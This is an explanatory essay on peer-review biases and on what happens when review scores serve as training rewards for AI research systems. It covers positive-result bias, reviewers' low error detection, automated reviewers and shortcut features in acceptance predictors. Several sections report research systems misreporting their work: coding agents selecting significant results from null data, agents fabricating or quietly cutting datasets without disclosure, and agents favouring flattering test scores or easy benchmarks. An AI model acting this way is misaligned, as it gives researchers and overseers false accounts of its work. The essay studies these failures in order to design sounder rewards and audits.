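Two preferences could make reviewers treat the versions differently. Reviewers may favour positive results, in which a treatment works or a difference appears, over null results, in which there is no clear effect. They may also favour results that agree with what they already believe (confirmation bias). Scientists mostly test ideas they expect to be right, so a positive result is usually also the expected one, which makes the two preferences easy to confuse.

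### Results for and against the reviewers' own school

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) recruited 75 referees from the guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal. Behaviourists and their critics were then arguing about whether rewarding children for a task later reduces their interest in it. Mahoney wrote up a fictitious experiment with preschool children and gave every referee the same introduction and methods, but varied the results. Some referees saw data that supported the behaviourists, while others saw the same data with the labels on two curves swapped, so that it supported the critics. The remaining referees got ambiguous results or none.

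Mahoney received 67 reviews, 12 to 14 for each version. Ratings ran from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant reject, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 accept.

| Results in the manuscript | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported behaviourism | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted behaviourism | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
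| None shown | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed, with a favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed, with an unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Unwelcome results lowered the manuscript's scores for methods and for the recommendation by about 0.8 standard deviations each. The error in the last column was an accidental typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked, and it gave an impossible number of children. Referees were nearly three times as likely to notice it when they disliked the findings.

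The supporting and contradicting versions both reported a clear effect, so the gap between them is evidence of confirmation bias rather than a preference for positive results. Mixed results did worst, whichever side the discussion took, which suggests that reviewers also dislike an unclear answer. The groups were small, though, and the methods ratings differed significantly only in the planned comparison between the supporting and contradicting versions, not across all five. Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for instead of measuring them.

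Reviewers' ratings of the methods correlated at 0.94 with their recommendations across the supporting and contradicting versions of the manuscript. Mahoney suspected a halo effect. A separate score for soundness may therefore give little protection against this bias, because the result affects that score too.

### One surgical trial with two outcomes

Emerson, Warme and colleagues ran a larger test with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Their manuscript described a made-up trial of whether patients need another 24 hours of antibiotics after surgery. In one version, one treatment worked better, and in the other there was no difference. Surgeons disagreed about the question at the time, and Seth Leopold, who led the team, thought either answer would matter equally to patients, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of the preference for positive results.

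Science News' *Journal bias* reports the figures that Leopold presented at a congress before publication. At one journal, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At the other, the figures were 97% and 90%, not a statistically significant difference. Reviewers also scored the positive version's methods higher, although the methods sections were identical. The team had planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found fewer of them in the positive one. The European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), lists the same three effects for the published trial.

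Two years before the trial, Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) had studied real submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, the journal with the larger gap, and found that it accepted positive and other studies at similar rates. They suggested that null results are rare in the field because researchers don't submit them. Both findings could be right. If researchers submit only their strongest null results, those papers could be accepted as often as weaker positive ones despite reviewers' bias against them. Editors may also correct for that bias. The trial is better evidence about review scores because its two versions described the same study.

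The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Discover describes a later field experiment in which reviewers for a psychology conference received dummy submissions. It found a smaller bias than most earlier studies.

### The null-result penalty among economists

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland et al., 2022) surveyed 480 economists from 200 leading institutions. Each read four short descriptions of hypothetical studies. In one, an $8,000 grant to low-income students raised their graduation rate by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 1.1 in the other. The standard error (the likely size of chance errors) was 2.9 in both. Only the larger effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time.

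The economists thought a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a relative drop of about a quarter. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower and its importance 0.33 standard deviations lower. PhD students and journal editors penalized null results by similar amounts. The quality penalty was larger when the description gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) instead of the standard error.

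Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part. Their publication estimates were guesses about what a journal would do, not recommendations, but their quality ratings were their own opinions and are closer to a real review score.

Chopra and colleagues then asked 95 PhD students and early-career researchers how precise each estimate was. The respondents rated null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the sample size and standard error were the same. Chopra and colleagues see this as a sign of faulty statistical reasoning. Some respondents may instead have understood "precise" relative to the size of the effect, since a standard error of 2.9 is large for an effect of 1.1 but modest for an effect of 6.6.

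### When the null result is the expected one

Preferences for positive and expected results are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. In an online experiment, 711 academic psychologists rated short abstracts about predicting people's behaviour from either personality traits or astrology, with the predictions succeeding in some versions and failing in others. The psychologists rated abstracts as higher quality when the results matched their expectations, so they favoured the astrology abstracts in which the predictions failed. Reviewers can therefore prefer a null result if they expect it.

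The economists' answers show signs of both preferences. Some descriptions included a forecast by experts. The penalty for a null result hardly changed when the experts had predicted no effect, which suggests that reviewers weren't only reacting to surprise. A forecast of a large effect increased the penalty by 6.3 points. Reviewers seem to penalize null results in general, and more so when an effect was expected, although the difference in the penalty between the two forecasts was only marginally significant.

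How strongly a reward would pick up these preferences depends on whether reviewers share them. Confirmation biases partly cancel, like reviewer noise, when a paper's reviewers hold opposing beliefs, but not in a field where nearly everyone believes the same thing. The null-result penalty was about the same for junior and senior economists and across specialisms, so it is probably shared almost everywhere in economics.

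### How much doubt does a surprising result deserve?

A reviewer can doubt a surprising result without being biased. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of a theory and 80% of studies are sound. Suppose also that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and an unsound study gets it 50% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities.

| | After the expected result | After the surprising result |
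| --- | --- | --- |
| The study is sound | 87% | 59% |
| The theory is right | 98% | 66% |

A fair reviewer can trust a surprising study less than an expected one, even if their methods sections are identical, because a surprising result is evidence of mistakes that the methods section doesn't reveal. Some of the gap in Mahoney's methods ratings could reflect this reasoning, as could the psychologists' distrust of studies in which astrology succeeded.

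But the fair reviewer's confidence in the theory also falls, from 90% to 66%. Bias begins when the reviewer counts the surprise twice, first lowering the chance that the study is sound to 59% because of its result, and then using that lower figure to decide how much the result should count. Confidence in the theory then falls only to 76%, ten points higher than is justified.

Unequal checking is a subtler problem, because it makes sense to spend more time looking for errors in a study that is more likely to contain them. If reviewers miss 75% of flaws in papers they agree with and 29% in papers they don't, and both sides submit equally many flawed papers, more than two and a half times as many flawed papers will get through on the side the reviewers agree with. Future reviewers will then base their 90% confidence on that literature.

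### Are null results less informative?

The best argument for preferring positive results is that we often learn more from them. How much we learn from a null result depends on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) uses figures meant to represent psychology before its recent reforms, with 10% of tested hypotheses true, 35% power and a 5% rate of false positives. Under these assumptions, a null result is correct 93% of the time and a significant one only 44%.

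*The Certainty Bound* concludes that null results are more informative here, but "more reliable" would be more accurate. The hypothesis already had a 90% chance of being false before the study, and a null result raises that by only three points. A significant result raises its chance of being true from 10% to 44%. With 95% power, the two outcomes would be equally strong evidence, each shifting the odds by a factor of 19.

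This defence probably works best in machine learning, where a method that works is useful immediately and a failure may be due to a bug or poor tuning. It is weaker for the economics example, because both versions had the same margin of error. The null result was compatible with a benefit as large as 6 points, and the positive result with one as small as 1. The defence also doesn't justify giving the positive version higher marks for an identical methods section.

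### Paying for selection

A modest preference for positive results has a much larger effect when experiments are easy to run. Suppose a system tests a useless idea with 20 independent experiments, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. It has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result, and it can report that experiment accurately and leave out the other 19. With the figures from *The Certainty Bound*, a significant result chosen this way has a 15% chance of being correct, down from 44% without this selection.

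If reviewers add one point for a positive result, an honest single test of a useless idea gains 0.05 points on average and the selective approach gains 0.64. Training will favour selection even if the bonus for positive results is small, provided that the extra experiments add more to the reward than they take away. The developer can also introduce selection when the system reports its work honestly. If a system writes 100 honest drafts, each about a different experiment, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, the bonus favours the luckiest result.

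Current AI agents already select results when asked for an interesting finding. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but their results were still invalid because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

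An agent's choices are easier to study than a person's because a developer can reset the agent and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues replay the agent on parts of the data and calculate

λ = P(the agent chooses this analysis | its p-value is as low as the one reported) / P(the agent chooses this analysis)

λ is 1 if the result has no influence on the choice. If λ is 2, a low p-value makes the agent twice as likely as usual to report the analysis, so by Bayes' rule a reported p-value of 0.03 should be corrected to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, one model was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked good, while another chose the same analysis every time.

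Selection can also take place in the conclusion. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that when two agents were told to choose the defensible result closest to a given hypothesis, their estimates barely moved, but one agent's usual verdict on the hypothesis flipped. The other agent supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 3 of 20.

Some AI research systems have a similar preference built into their internal rewards. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two systems sets of five candidate experiments and reversed the scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for the final evaluation. The candidate with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. The 2025 version of the AI Scientist never chose that candidate before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.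 For the other system, Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Luo and colleagues did not find that either system deliberately chose flattering metrics.

A reviewer who sees only the paper can do little about this kind of selection. A language model looking for it was right 53.5% of the time when it had only the paper and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

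### Judging the study before the results exist

The main remedy among human researchers is the registered report. Reviewers judge the question and methods before the authors collect any data. The journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors follow their plan, so they gain nothing by hiding null results.

Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may come from the choice of topic, since many early registered reports tried to replicate findings that people already doubted. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe, especially when studies have low power.

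Mahoney's experiment also supports hiding results from reviewers. Referees who saw no results recommended the manuscript about as strongly as those who saw welcome results (3.4 against 3.2). But hiding results doesn't remove every preference, since one referee who saw none wrote that only one particular outcome would merit publication. Referees' agreement on the methods was also close to zero across the whole experiment, so a score based on methods alone could be very noisy.

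A milder version initially withholds a finished study's results from reviewers. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a trial of this at the journal *BMC Psychology*. Human authors still know their results and may never submit null ones. The method could work better as a reward signal for an AI system, because the system gains nothing from choosing a positive result if its judge can't see that result or infer it from the rest of the text.

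Registration is easier to cheat when experiments take minutes, because a system could run 20 of them, pick the best result and then write a plan that predicts it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect analyses based on language models and proposes registering them for the next model instead, since nobody can try out an analysis on a model that doesn't exist yet. During training, a developer can do something simpler and score the plan before giving the system the data or computing power to carry it out. The drawback is that a judge who sees only plans has more reason to prefer familiar ideas, as with grant proposals.

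### Automated reviewers and null results

There is much less evidence about automated reviewers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, lists a preference for positive outcomes among the biases that language models may inherit from their training data, but doesn't measure it. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates that about 92% of published hypotheses in psychology appear successful while only about 36% of findings replicate, and argues that AI research systems more than double this kind of distortion. It gets that factor by multiplying three assumed numbers, so the calculation illustrates the concern but doesn't test it.

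*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that automated reviewers may be bad at spotting flawed work because their training data contains so little about failure. It proposes comparing their reviews with and without examples of failed research, but reports no results. Reward models trained on reviews could have the same gap. If authors rarely submit null results, the training data will include few of them, even among rejected papers.

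A developer could test a particular reward model by repeating Mahoney's experiment on it, swapping only the results in a few hundred papers. The model would have no memory of the other version, so it could score both versions of each paper, which no human referee could do fairly.

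## How closely reviewers check claims, code and supplements

A review score can reflect an error only if the reviewer notices it. Reviewers of an empirical paper mostly rely on the authors' account of what they did. They can check whether the numbers are consistent and whether the conclusions follow, and with more effort they can read the appendix or run the code.

### Errors planted in medical papers

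The most direct way to measure what reviewers notice is to insert known errors into a paper and count how many they report. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) did this with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Every reviewer got the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

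Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. This gap is partly expected, since a serious error is a good reason to reject. But wanting to reject a paper could also make reviewers more likely to find its errors. In Mahoney's experiment, referees who disliked the findings were much more likely to spot a mistake. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to detect most major errors, especially those about the context of a study.

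In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors to reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal, and about two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that its results didn't support its conclusions. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper and received 221 reports on it. On average, reviewers commented on two of the weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference to that number.

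Several reviewers together will find more errors than one, but perhaps not as many more as one would hope. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of catching any given major error, three reviewers will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³). But some errors are harder to detect than others. Suppose three of the nine major errors each have a 70% chance of detection and the other six only 10%. The average reviewer still finds 2.7, but three reviewers together find about 4.5, so all three miss about half the major errors.

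Training doesn't help much. Schroter and colleagues had randomly assigned some reviewers to a workshop or a self-taught course. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomised trials, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. ASAPbio's summary of the *BMJ* trial says the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers also didn't work much longer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives an average of 117 minutes per review with training and 108.5 without, a difference too small to count as an effect. The standard deviation in the trained group was 69 minutes, so some reviewers must have spent far less than two hours.

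### What machine-learning reviewers say they checked

NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 had to rate their confidence in each review from 1 to 5. Only those who chose 5 claimed to have "checked the math/other details carefully". The label for 4 didn't mention checking. Reviewers who chose 3 or lower stated that they had not checked these details carefully, although 3 still meant they were "fairly confident" in their assessment.

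Reviewers also had to report how many hours they had spent, but they weren't asked whether they had opened the code or the appendix. Beygelzimer and colleagues reprint the form but don't report the hours in their analysis. A developer who averages overall scores, as Weng and colleagues did for CycleReviewer, also loses the little information there is about checking, because a 7 counts the same whether or not the reviewer checked the mathematics.

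The 2021 consistency experiment gives a rough idea of what reviewers can miss. One committee had recommended a spotlight for one of the four papers that NeurIPS later rejected for fatal flaws. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both papers. The experiment could only uncover flaws that at least one committee found.

Papers usually come with more material than a reviewer could check in two hours. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The median paper had a main text of 8,500 words and 18 code files, and one had 8,285 files. Kim and colleagues say that human reviewers who are short of time often skip inspecting code and cross-checking the literature. This claim comes from earlier work, not their own measurements,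 but it is easy to believe given how much material there is.

In one test, three language models reviewed papers with access to each paper's text, supplements and code, and 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from the AI and human reviews. One AI reviewer read the code for a molecular simulation and saw that it passed a matrix straight to a standard solver, with no safeguard for matrices that the solver can't handle. It then ran the solver on such a matrix and confirmed that it failed. A reader of the manuscript would have learned only that the method solves this type of equation.

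GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for those from each paper's best-rated human reviewer. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, and they tended to lose track of content spread across long papers and supplements. These journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the comparison provides little evidence of how either kind of reviewer would handle a badly flawed paper.

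### Checklists and code policies

Conferences have tried to make up for limited checking by asking authors to vouch for their own work. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which authors state whether they have included items such as complete proofs, error bars and the code needed to reproduce the main results. Authors may answer no. Beygelzimer and colleagues answered no to sharing code and data on the checklist for their own report, because the data would have identified people.

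A checklist may well remind a careful author of something they forgot, but it adds little to a reward signal because a language model can write "yes" whether or not it is true. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that gave authors feedback on their checklists, and Baumann and colleagues describe the outcome as helpful but gameable. Requiring authors to submit code is more useful because it makes a check possible, but someone still has to check the code.

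The measured effects come from medicine and are small. Cochrane combined two trials, with 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items reported adequately rose by 2 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6. This is some evidence against reminding reviewers, but not against asking authors to fill in a checklist, as NeurIPS does.

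*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The reviewers could have found the rest from the papers alone, because the deficiencies were required details that the papers left out.

### Invented references in published papers

Checking that a cited paper exists takes less expertise than almost any other check. In *Reader response*, the blogger ronlitman summarises an audit of 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers from 2023 to 2026. An automated system looked up 97.1 million of their references and identified 4,046 as fabrications, in 2,810 papers. Over the whole period, about one paper in 880 had a fabricated reference. The rate was about one in 2,828 in 2023 and has risen sharply since.

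The true number could be lower, because the system had a precision of 91% and some of the references it flagged were probably real. It could also be higher, because the system couldn't verify another 28 million references, and invented sources seem less likely than real ones to have a valid database number. Either way, nearly all published papers pass this test. The few that fail are still informative, because their editors and reviewers could have caught the problem by searching for a title.

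### The AAAI-26 trial of AI reviews

Automated reviewers don't run out of time in the way human reviewers do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large conference that ran its reviewing in late 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in that order. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

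Authors and committee members rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews had their largest advantage in identifying technical errors, scoring 0.67 points higher than human reviews. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves, and more likely to dwell on minor issues. These are impressions from people who chose to answer, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Nobody checked whether the errors listed in the AI reviews were real.

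In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues had a language model make 783 damaging edits to papers from the previous year's conference. A second model judged whether each review had identified the edit.

| Planted error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
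| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The 64% isn't directly comparable with the 30% or so that *BMJ* reviewers found, because no human reviewed these papers with the planted errors, and the errors were of different kinds. A language model's edits may also be easy for another language model to spot. Every edit was to the text of the paper, so the test doesn't cover mistakes in code or data. The table does show that the set-up matters a lot. A developer who uses an automated reviewer with one simple prompt may be missing many errors that the same model could catch with a better set-up.

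A review system can also find an error and leave it out of the final review. The significance stage caught 53% of the planted significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. Problems described in a written review may also have little effect on the score. At AAAI-26, the AI reviews contained no scores, and only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Liu and colleagues cite the BadScientist experiment, in which some automated reviewers raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers but still gave them scores high enough for acceptance. A reward based on the score alone would not reflect those concerns.

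### Auditing AI research with and without the logs

Even the most careful reader can't see some flaws in a paper. Luo and colleagues studied this problem in the same experiments that revealed a bias towards good test results in Agent Laboratory and the 2025 version of the AI Scientist. They gave the systems an invented research task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in either system's training data.

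In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. An honest method should then score at most about 80% or 70%, and a clearly higher score suggests that something is wrong. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist seems to have peeked at the test data. But in one run Agent Laboratory scored 71% where the limit was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run it made up a dataset to save time. Its papers didn't mention either change. The AI Scientist also cut down or replaced the data in several runs, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

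In another experiment, each system had to choose four datasets from a list of 20 to test its method on. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous result on each dataset, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. A paper with results on four datasets would look normal to a reviewer.

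Luo and colleagues then built an auditor, a language model with written rules for detecting five kinds of flaw: poorly chosen benchmarks, data leakage (information from the test data reaching the training process), misused metrics, selective reporting, and undisclosed changes to the data. Half of the cases they gave it contained the flaw in question.

| Evidence available to the auditor | Accuracy | F1 score |
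| --- | --- | --- |
| Manuscript | 53.7% | 0.42 |
| Manuscript, logs and code | 81.5% | 0.81 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. If both measures cover the same cases, the auditor flagged about a third of the flawed projects and a quarter of the clean ones when it had only the manuscript, and nearly four fifths of the flawed projects and about a sixth of the clean ones when it had the logs and code. The 2025 preprint reported accuracies of 51% with only the manuscript and 74% with the logs and code, so the difference doesn't depend on one version of the audit.

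The 81.5% probably overstates how well an auditor would do in practice. Luo and colleagues wrote rules for these particular flaws, and they created some of the flawed examples, including all the cases of data leakage and misused metrics, by altering normal projects. They say the method may not work on subtler flaws or on kinds it wasn't designed for. The auditor was also a language model, and human experts might get more than 53.7% from the manuscripts, but not much more for flaws that leave no trace in the text. For example, if a system ran five experiments and wrote up one, the other four would appear only in the logs.

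Liu and colleagues note that the independent test of the 2024 AI Scientist found incorrect or invented numerical results in four of its seven papers.

### How unchecked work affects the reward

Whether a flaw is rewarded depends on how often reviewers find it. Suppose data leakage makes a paper's results look better, adding one point to the score when the reviewer misses the leak, but the score drops by three points when the reviewer finds it. The leak then raises the average score if reviewers find it less than a quarter of the time. At a detection rate of 30%, about that of the *BMJ* reviewers, it lowers the average score by 0.2 points. If the leak shows up only in the code and one reviewer in twenty opens the code, it raises the average score by 0.8 points.

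A reward model that reads only the text weakens the deterrent further, even when some of the original reviewers did check the code. For example, if half of a group of equally well-written past papers have a serious bug in their code, and one reviewer in ten runs the code and takes four points off for a bug, the group's average score falls by 0.2 points. The text doesn't show which papers have bugs, so a reward model that predicts the average score will take 0.2 points off every paper in the group. It treats the careful reviewers' findings as reviewer noise, and a system trained on its scores gains nothing by fixing a bug. CycleResearcher is the extreme case because it had no experiments to check.

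Effort then tends to move to the parts of a paper that do affect the score. Liu and colleagues describe this with a model from game theory. Authors choose between work aimed at acceptance and more exploratory work, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and relying on cheap signals of quality. If *y* is the share of reviews that rely on cheap signals, the advantage of aiming for acceptance is

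advantage = *c* + *B* · [(1 − *y*) · Δ₁ + *y* · Δ₂]

where *c* is the cost it saves the author and *B* is the value of getting a paper accepted. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences it makes to the chance of acceptance under careful and superficial review. Take *c* = 1 and *B* = 10, and let work aimed at acceptance do 20 percentage points worse under careful review but 10 points better under superficial review. The advantage is then 3*y* − 1, so aiming for acceptance pays once more than a third of reviews are superficial, even though careful reviewers dislike the results.

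In the full model, a large number of such papers also makes reviewers busier, so they check less. A research community can then settle into either of two stable states, with or without careful review, depending on where it starts. Liu and colleagues say their numbers are illustrative and not a forecast for any particular conference. The first half of the argument applies to training more easily than the second. A fixed reward model that receives only the text is roughly equivalent to a community with *y* = 1, which has no careful reviewers.

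### Review was designed for honest authors

Conference organisers could fairly object that they never promised reviewers would verify papers. Reviewers assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe and reported them in good faith, and judge whether the work would then be interesting and convincing. Other researchers find many of the remaining errors later, when they try to build on a paper. NeurIPS acknowledged this in its confidence labels, which let a reviewer recommend acceptance while stating on the same form that they hadn't checked the details. Luo and colleagues say that current review practices are designed mainly for research by human authors and focus on the final manuscript.

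This seems right as a defence of reviewers, since an unpaid volunteer can't reasonably be expected to rerun 18 files of code in an evening. It is a much weaker defence of using their scores as a reward, because most of the protection against hidden flaws came from the authors. If reviewers can't see a flaw, they accept flawed and sound papers at the same rate, so flawed papers are as common among accepted papers as among submissions. If 5% of submissions hide a serious flaw, about 5% of accepted papers will too, which a field can tolerate. If half of an AI system's drafts hide one, half of its accepted papers will too, or more if the flaw makes the results look better.

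## Superficial features in models that predict acceptance

A reward model trained on past decisions can use any feature of a paper's text or layout that was more common in accepted papers. Some of these are shortcut features, which are superficial properties that predict acceptance in past data without making a paper better. A model that relies on them can predict acceptance accurately without measuring the quality of the research.

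### A page header that gave the answer away

In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Jia-Bin Huang (2018) trained an image classifier to tell papers at large computer-vision conferences from papers at their workshops by appearance alone. The downloaded files had a header on the first page that revealed which kind of paper it was. With the header left in, the classifier was 100% accurate on both the training and test papers. Huang removed the header before the main experiment.

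Developers hold back test papers to catch a model that has only memorised its training examples. That didn't help here, because the test papers had the same header.

Later datasets contain less obvious versions of the same problem. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) audited the 2022 papers that the AI Scientist's developers used to test its first reviewer. All the accepted papers showed their authors' names, but only 0.6% of the rejected ones did, because the accepted papers were final versions and the rejected ones were anonymous submissions. For ICLR 2024, Konan and colleagues removed the names and blanked out the same areas of the page images. Their image model still did suspiciously well, apparently because the introduction started at a different height in the final versions, so they dropped that year. CycleReviewer was trained on ICLR 2024 papers, which may have contained similar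 cues unless its developers had saved the anonymous versions.

Careful cleaning can remove names and headers. It can't remove cues that come from how people write papers.

### Appendices, theorems and full pages

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public dataset of peer reviews for research. It has 14,784 papers, including 427 ICLR submissions and 11,778 preprints. Kang and colleagues counted a preprint as probably rejected if its authors had posted it around a conference deadline and it never appeared at one of the main venues. They trained simple classifiers to predict acceptance from the words of the abstract and 22 other features, such as the length of the title and the number of equations.

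| Papers | Accuracy of always predicting rejection | Accuracy of the best classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2017 | 57.6% | 65.3% |
| Preprints on language processing | 68.9% | 75.7% |
| Preprints on machine learning | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| Preprints on artificial intelligence | 92.1% | 92.6% |

For ICLR, the most useful single feature was whether the paper had an appendix. Removing that feature lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the number of theorems and 3.5 for whether the abstract contained "state of the art". These figures are very uncertain because Kang and colleagues set aside only 5% of each part of the dataset for testing. That would be about 21 ICLR papers, so the appendix feature may have changed the prediction for just one of them. Among the preprints, where the test set was much larger, removing any single feature lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

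Kang and colleagues point out that their classifiers were too simple to assess the quality of the work. They suggest that some of the features either are associated with strong papers or bias reviewers. In the reviews they collected from ACL 2017, a language-processing conference, overall scores had a correlation of 0.59 with scores for substance, which measured the amount of work and not its quality, but only 0.01 with scores for soundness. This may be why an appendix might help, since appendices and theorems are visible signs of a lot of work. The ACL sample was small, though, and covered only authors and reviewers who had agreed to share their material.

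*Deep Paper Gestalt* classified papers by their appearance alone. Jia-Bin Huang arranged each paper's first eight pages in a grid and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, far too small to read. He trained the classifier on 4,640 papers from the main conferences between 2013 and 2017 and more than 1,100 workshop papers, which stood in for rejected papers because the real ones weren't public. On 978 conference papers and 247 workshop papers from 2018, the classifier was 92% accurate, compared with 80% for labeling every paper a conference paper.

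The classifier mostly marked papers down for a partly empty last page or for having no figure at the top of the first page. It gave *Deep Paper Gestalt* itself a 97.4% chance of being a bad paper, which Huang attributed mainly to the paper's incomplete pages. These cues may partly reflect the difference between workshop and conference papers. Huang excluded papers shorter than seven pages, but a seven-page workshop paper still had a blank eighth page. The 92% therefore isn't a measure of how well appearance predicts rejection.

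### How much large models add to simple counts

Wu and colleagues describe in their survey how predictors have moved from features like these to whole papers, which language models have been able to process since about 2023. PaperScorer, one of the most recent predictors, is a set of models that Konan and colleagues fine-tuned to predict acceptance from either a paper's text or images of its pages. They used 24,888 ICLR submissions and 83,656 preprints, half accepted and half rejected, and removed everything that identified the authors. They also fitted a simple statistical model to features that a short program can count.

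| Predictor | Accuracy on ICLR papers | Accuracy on preprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Counted features | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Best general-purpose model tested | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

For ICLR, predicting acceptance from simple counts achieves about three fifths of the best PaperScorer model's improvement over guessing. Adding those counts as input to the image version of PaperScorer didn't improve it, perhaps because it had already picked up much of the same information.

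Length was the strongest feature in both sets of papers. With the other features equal, a paper one standard deviation longer than average (on a logarithmic scale) had about 1.6 times the odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. References to appendices were also associated with higher odds, and long sentences with lower odds. The word "novel" made almost no difference. Mentioning limitations was associated with slightly lower odds in both sets, so a reward that included this effect would slightly penalise papers for disclosing their limitations.

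Length isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a paper with more experiments needs more space. It may also partly be a result of the review process. The ICLR files date from after the authors' response, when some authors would have added material that reviewers had asked for, and the preprints of accepted papers could be versions uploaded after review. (Kang and colleagues used only the first version of each preprint.)

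Even a perfect judge couldn't predict every decision, because committees disagree. If a randomly chosen committee would accept a paper with probability *p*, two committees disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Konan and colleagues take an average *p* of 26% and an average disagreement rate of 23% from the NeurIPS experiments, and fit a beta distribution to *p*. Someone who knew every paper's *p* would then be right 80.2% of the time on an equal mix of accepted and rejected papers. But the 26% excludes withdrawn papers, while the 23% includes them. Excluding them from both raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%, and the same calculation then gives a maximum accuracy of about 76%.

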